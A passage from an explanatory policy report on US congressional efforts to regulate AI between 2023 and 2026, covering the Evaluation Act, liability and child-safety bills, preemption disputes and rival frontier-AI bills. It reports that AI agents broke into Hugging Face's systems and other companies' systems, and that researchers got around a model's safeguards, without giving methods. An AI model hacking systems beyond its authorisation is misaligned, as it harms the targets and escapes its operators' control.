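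The better argument for the bill may be that it addresses a criticism of the framework. CSET had wanted the government to define the harms before licensing developers, and Carpenter and Ezell had stressed how uncertain those harms were. A period of compulsory testing would give Congress evidence on both points before it chose a permanent system.

Patrick Coyle, who writes about security regulation for chemical plants, doubted that the programme would remain a research exercise. Coyle (2025), *Review*, called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because it combines compulsory disclosure with fines, and noted that nothing in it forbids the department to regulate. He was right about the pressure on companies, but a federal agency generally needs authority from Congress to issue binding rules. The department could not add a passing grade simply because the bill does not prohibit one.

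Coyle also pointed out that the bill provides no new funding. Testers as skilled as the best attackers are expensive, and so is the computing they would need. The department would have to take the money from other work or wait for Congress to appropriate it. The bill calls for advice on additional funding only in the plan due at day 360, when the department should already have been testing for months.

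The bill's lack of rules for protecting model weights is a more serious omission. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, and a government store of several companies' weights would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Coyle added that the bill does not limit the department's freedom to share what it collects, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. That Act exempts trade secrets and classified material, so a public request would probably not expose a model's weights. The department could also avoid holding copies by testing systems on the developers' own computers, since the bill allows but does not require it to request weights. Congress would still do well to write these protections into the bill.

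The computing threshold could become outdated in two ways. Biometric Update noted that better algorithms can improve a model without a proportional increase in training compute, which would leave some dangerous systems below the threshold. Cheaper computing would also bring more companies above it. But a fixed number lets Fernhill estimate before training whether the bill applies, which the framework's term "sophisticated general-purpose" did not. The plan for permanent oversight would have to address improvements in algorithms, but changing the threshold would still require a new law.

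Opinions also differ on whether the Energy Department should run the programme. Biometric Update observed that the department operates some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has long experience of national security research. It could therefore begin classified testing sooner than a new agency. But the framework had called for an independent body, and the energy secretary answers to the president. FedScoop noted that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sought to expand energy capacity and speed up permits for data centres. A department that helps to power the AI industry might be reluctant to publicise the dangers of the industry's products, and the bill omits the conflict-of-interest rules that the framework proposed for its oversight body.

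Even good tests before release will miss some problems. Daniel Ho of Stanford, speaking about AI policy in general, urged lawmakers to combine such tests with reports of harm after release, according to Biometric Update. The senators' most surprising omission from the Evaluation Act is a standing duty to report incidents, since their framework included incident reporting and even some critics of licensing supported it.

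### Separate bills on data, liability and children

Four other bills took up parts of the framework. None of them centres on its export controls or its proposal to watermark deepfakes.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367) on 21 July 2025. It develops the framework's proposals for consumer control over data and a private right of action. Townhall reported that a person could sue any company that used their personal data or copyrighted work without clear consent, and that a company asking for consent would have to name every third party that would get access to the data. Blumenthal argued in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Senator Hawley's office, that consumers should not have to rely "on government enforcement alone". Developers train many models on material from enormous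 numbers of people, so getting everyone's consent would be very hard. The wtfvote.us page *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

Hawley worked on general liability with Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and they introduced the AI LEAD Act at the end of September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims when a system causes harm, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. The office compared this with a parent's right to sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures a child.

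This partly answers a question the framework left open. The man who was injured after following medical advice from Fernhill's model could argue that the model was defective, and the court could draw on many past cases about faulty designs and missing warnings. He would still have to show what a non-defective chatbot would have told him. Past cases would help less with this, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time.

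The GUARD Act, which deals with chatbots and minors, has advanced further. Hawley leads it, and its original cosponsors were Blumenthal, Katie Britt, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy. Seven more senators had joined by 10 December 2025, bringing the total to five Republicans and seven Democrats, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Hawley's office. The Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* (2026), from the same office.

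For minors, the committee's version would ban AI companions, which simulate personal relationships or emotional interactions. Chatbots would have to tell all users that they are not human and not licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves or commit violence. *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, the original summary from Senator Blumenthal's office, mentioned crimes only for sexual content. These rules are considerably more precise than the framework, which called for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children but did not name any.

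Unlike the framework, the GUARD Act as introduced gave families no right to sue. Roll Call's *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill* (2025) reported that the bill's sponsors used this to appeal to technology companies, presenting it as "incredibly modest". Hawley also said that Congress needed other enforcement mechanisms, and Blumenthal agreed.

The newest bill responds to the hacking incidents of 2026. Hawley and Murphy, Blumenthal's fellow Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 (Targeted News Service). It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Johnson (2026) explained in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors under that law must prove a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. That is hard to prove when no employee told the agents to break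 in.

The bill would set different rules for the companies that build agents and the people who run them. According to 葉, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and Murphy wants executives to risk prison. State attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government, a role similar to the one the framework had suggested for the states.

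Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use the present law against such hacks, but he was unsure that amending it would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral between technologies. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, thought the existing law might apply more broadly, arguing that after several incidents a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents could do. The "should have known" test would make that argument easier to win, but would also expose people to criminal penalties for something close to carelessness. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified on 30 September, preferred to rely more on civil law and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would remove the need to prove intent or carelessness.

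## Why neither the framework nor the testing bill has become law

Hawley and Blumenthal never turned the framework into legislative text, so the Senate had nothing to vote on. They introduced the Evaluation Act as a bill, but in September 2026, almost a year later, they were still asking congressional leaders for a vote.

### 2023 and 2024: no text, and a separate process

Blumenthal had hoped for detailed legislation by the end of 2023, but by then he and Hawley had produced only narrower bills, such as the one on Section 230. It is unclear why they stopped at an outline. A full bill would have forced them to settle the questions that the framework left open, and any answer would probably have lost them supporters. Hawley would also have had to agree to the detailed powers of a new regulator.

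Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was Senate majority leader until January 2025, ran a separate process of nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives briefed senators. The forums led to a roadmap in 2024. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) describes it as emphasising new funding and containing little on guardrails. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) lists national security and the effects of AI on workers among its other priorities.

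Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, believe that holding meetings in private helped to stall legislation. They argue that without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg wrote to Schumer in June 2023 to object to the private meetings, so they are not neutral observers. They also report Schumer's explanation that Senate Republicans walked away from negotiations.

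The secrecy argument does not fit the framework well, because Blumenthal and Hawley held three public hearings in 2023 and their proposal stalled anyway. Schumer's account fits the vote count better, because Democrats could not pass a bill alone. But he controlled the Senate's schedule and had an obvious interest in blaming Republicans. Neither account explains why the framework never became a bill.

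### Sixty votes and two committees

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority prolongs debate to prevent a final vote. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats in 2023 and 2024, so they needed nine Republicans. Republicans held 53 seats after January 2025 and needed seven Democrats. Solender calls bipartisanship a crucial first step for this reason. The Hawley–Blumenthal partnership had taken that step, but with only one senator from each party, it was still far short of 60 votes.

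Committees are an earlier obstacle. The Senate refers each bill to the committee responsible for its subject, and the chair decides whether to hold a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The framework came from the Judiciary Committee, but the Evaluation Act went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, was working on a different AI bill with Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota.

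Cruz had scheduled an AI markup before the August 2026 recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In September he said his committee was "working hard" on a possible new markup, but asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

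The GUARD Act had an easier route through the Judiciary Committee, where both senators sit. Its subject also helped, since few politicians want to vote against protecting children from chatbots.

### The White House and state laws

From 2025 onwards, much of the argument in Congress concerned state AI laws rather than federal testing. In November 2025, Republicans tried again to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They wanted to attach the measure to the annual defence bill but had to drop it. Thune called it "controversial" and said that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The same article cites a Forbes estimate that lobbyists were spending $150 million on the fight. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which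 had welcomed the Evaluation Act, was a leading defender of state laws.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration still needed Congress if it wanted a single national rule.

Supporters of preemption say companies need one standard instead of fifty. Opponents fear Congress will replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption on those terms. The dispute intensified again in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft. It would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. In Roll Call's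 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of ARI called this a "generational mistake". LawAI, a legal research group, considered the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

These disputes probably hurt the Evaluation Act's chances, although they weren't about the bill itself and their effect on it can only be inferred. The people with the most influence over the schedule were negotiating packages that traded safety rules for preemption, and a stand-alone testing bill offered no such trade.

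The administration also preferred to act without new legislation. At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced new AI models. That month the Commerce Department also imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The department lifted the controls later in June.

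That episode partly supports Trump's later claim that the government already has "tremendous" power over AI companies. But stopping access to two models after a problem was found is very different from requiring every developer of advanced AI to submit to tests.

### The push for a vote in September 2026

The senators' case became more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July and several current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly in early September that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. Solender reported on 15 September that Hawley and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders to press for a vote on the Evaluation Act. They wrote that the hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do to the country's cyber infrastructure.

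Hawley made a milder argument to reporters. He said he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally, but he wanted to "firm it up" to make sure it continued. This was a sensible way to approach fellow Republicans, because it presented the bill as an extension of what Trump's officials were doing. But it gave Trump little reason to replace an arrangement he could change at will with one fixed in law.

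The day before, Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The House speaker, Mike Johnson of Louisiana, said that companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on AI development would cost America its lead over China. His point about China is a better argument against a pause than against the Evaluation Act, which would let development continue during testing, though slow tests could still delay releases.

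The Senate's leaders were less dismissive but offered no vote. Thune called his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, the "right approach", but he was unsure it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw no proposal ready for a vote and said time was short. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

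Kennedy, who had predicted in 2023 that Congress would take only small steps, now planned to seek unanimous consent for one such step, a bill that would require a "kill switch" controlled by companies rather than the government. He said anything larger "would be impossible" before the midterm elections, and probably also in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

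A Senate vote in September would not have been enough, because Johnson signalled that the House would not act before it left for six weeks, until after election day. Some House Democrats asked him to postpone the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

The incidents also led some of the bill's likely supporters to ask for more than it offered. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders in a letter that any federal framework must let the government set binding safety standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. The Evaluation Act, which sets no threshold for passing its tests, would not have met those demands on its own.

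The White House offered a voluntary alternative. On 29 September Trump met technology executives, and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". Duball described the agreement as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposed.

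The next day Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. He had invited Altman, who declined; OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before. Blumenthal urged colleagues to support the Evaluation Act, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments. But Roll Call found that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel stayed closer to the president. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. The subcommittee could not advance the bill, which was still with the Commerce Committee.

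### Rival bills

The Evaluation Act was also one of several AI safety bills competing for limited Senate time. Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were drafting a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan, citing Reuters, reported in mid-September that the three senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The bill's requirements increase with the size of the developer, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. In comments that Capitol Releases collected, Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI praised the bill for narrower preemption than the draft's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin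 and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan later revised the bill again and that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a narrower bill. It would require a kill switch in the most powerful models and fine companies up to $20 million a day for ignoring a federal shutdown order.

| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a model | Effect on state laws |
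|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Unsettled; Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts | The federal government; the company could appeal to a federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Obernolte–Trahan FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Independent auditors | No blocking power in the sponsors' summary | Sets one national standard for transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk |
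| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | Independent organisations, under a new Commerce Department regulator | The federal government | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| Lieu–Moran bill, July 2026 | No testing programme reported | The Department of Homeland Security, in emergencies such as loss of control | No override reported |

Unlike these bills, the Evaluation Act would give testing to the Energy Department and keep much of it classified. Trahan criticized that kind of arrangement in September, saying her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public can see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". The Evaluation Act also includes no power to block models that test badly, which makes it weaker than the Thune–Klobuchar draft, even though that draft came from senators closer to the Republican leadership.

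Roll Call judged in mid-September that neither party had united behind a plan and that no bill had enough support to move. The leaders' remarks support this assessment. It is less clear whether the Evaluation Act would have passed as the only proposal, since Trump and Johnson objected to regulation in general and not to this bill in particular.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their own community, so many may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than safety tests.

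The new majority will choose the committee chairs and control the schedule. Cantwell would normally replace Cruz at Commerce, and she has published her own framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer for the leadership, and his AI plan includes mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers. Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation and an agenda ready for January.

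AI bills may also become less divided among committees. In a letter to both candidates, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and proposed a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen wants a joint House–Senate committee.

Supporters will still be short of votes. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, which would leave them four short of 60. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which in a full Senate means 67 votes, including at least 11 Republicans. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto should push Congress towards light rules, the outcome Cato prefers.

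The administration has shown little sign of changing course. In early December it set dates for the September accord instead of backing a law. The six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

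Members of Congress have meanwhile moved on to more demanding proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, one Republican and two Democrats, released an outline on 19 November (Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and later a draft of their SAFE AI Act. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, which the Evaluation Act does not clearly require. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require a licence before release, reviving the central idea of the 2023 framework.

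Hashim and colleagues count these two and Trahan's revised bill as the three serious frontier AI bills now under consideration. They do not include the Evaluation Act, which will lapse with every other unpassed bill when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Hawley and Blumenthal would then have to reintroduce it. As of early December, neither appears to have announced a plan to do so.
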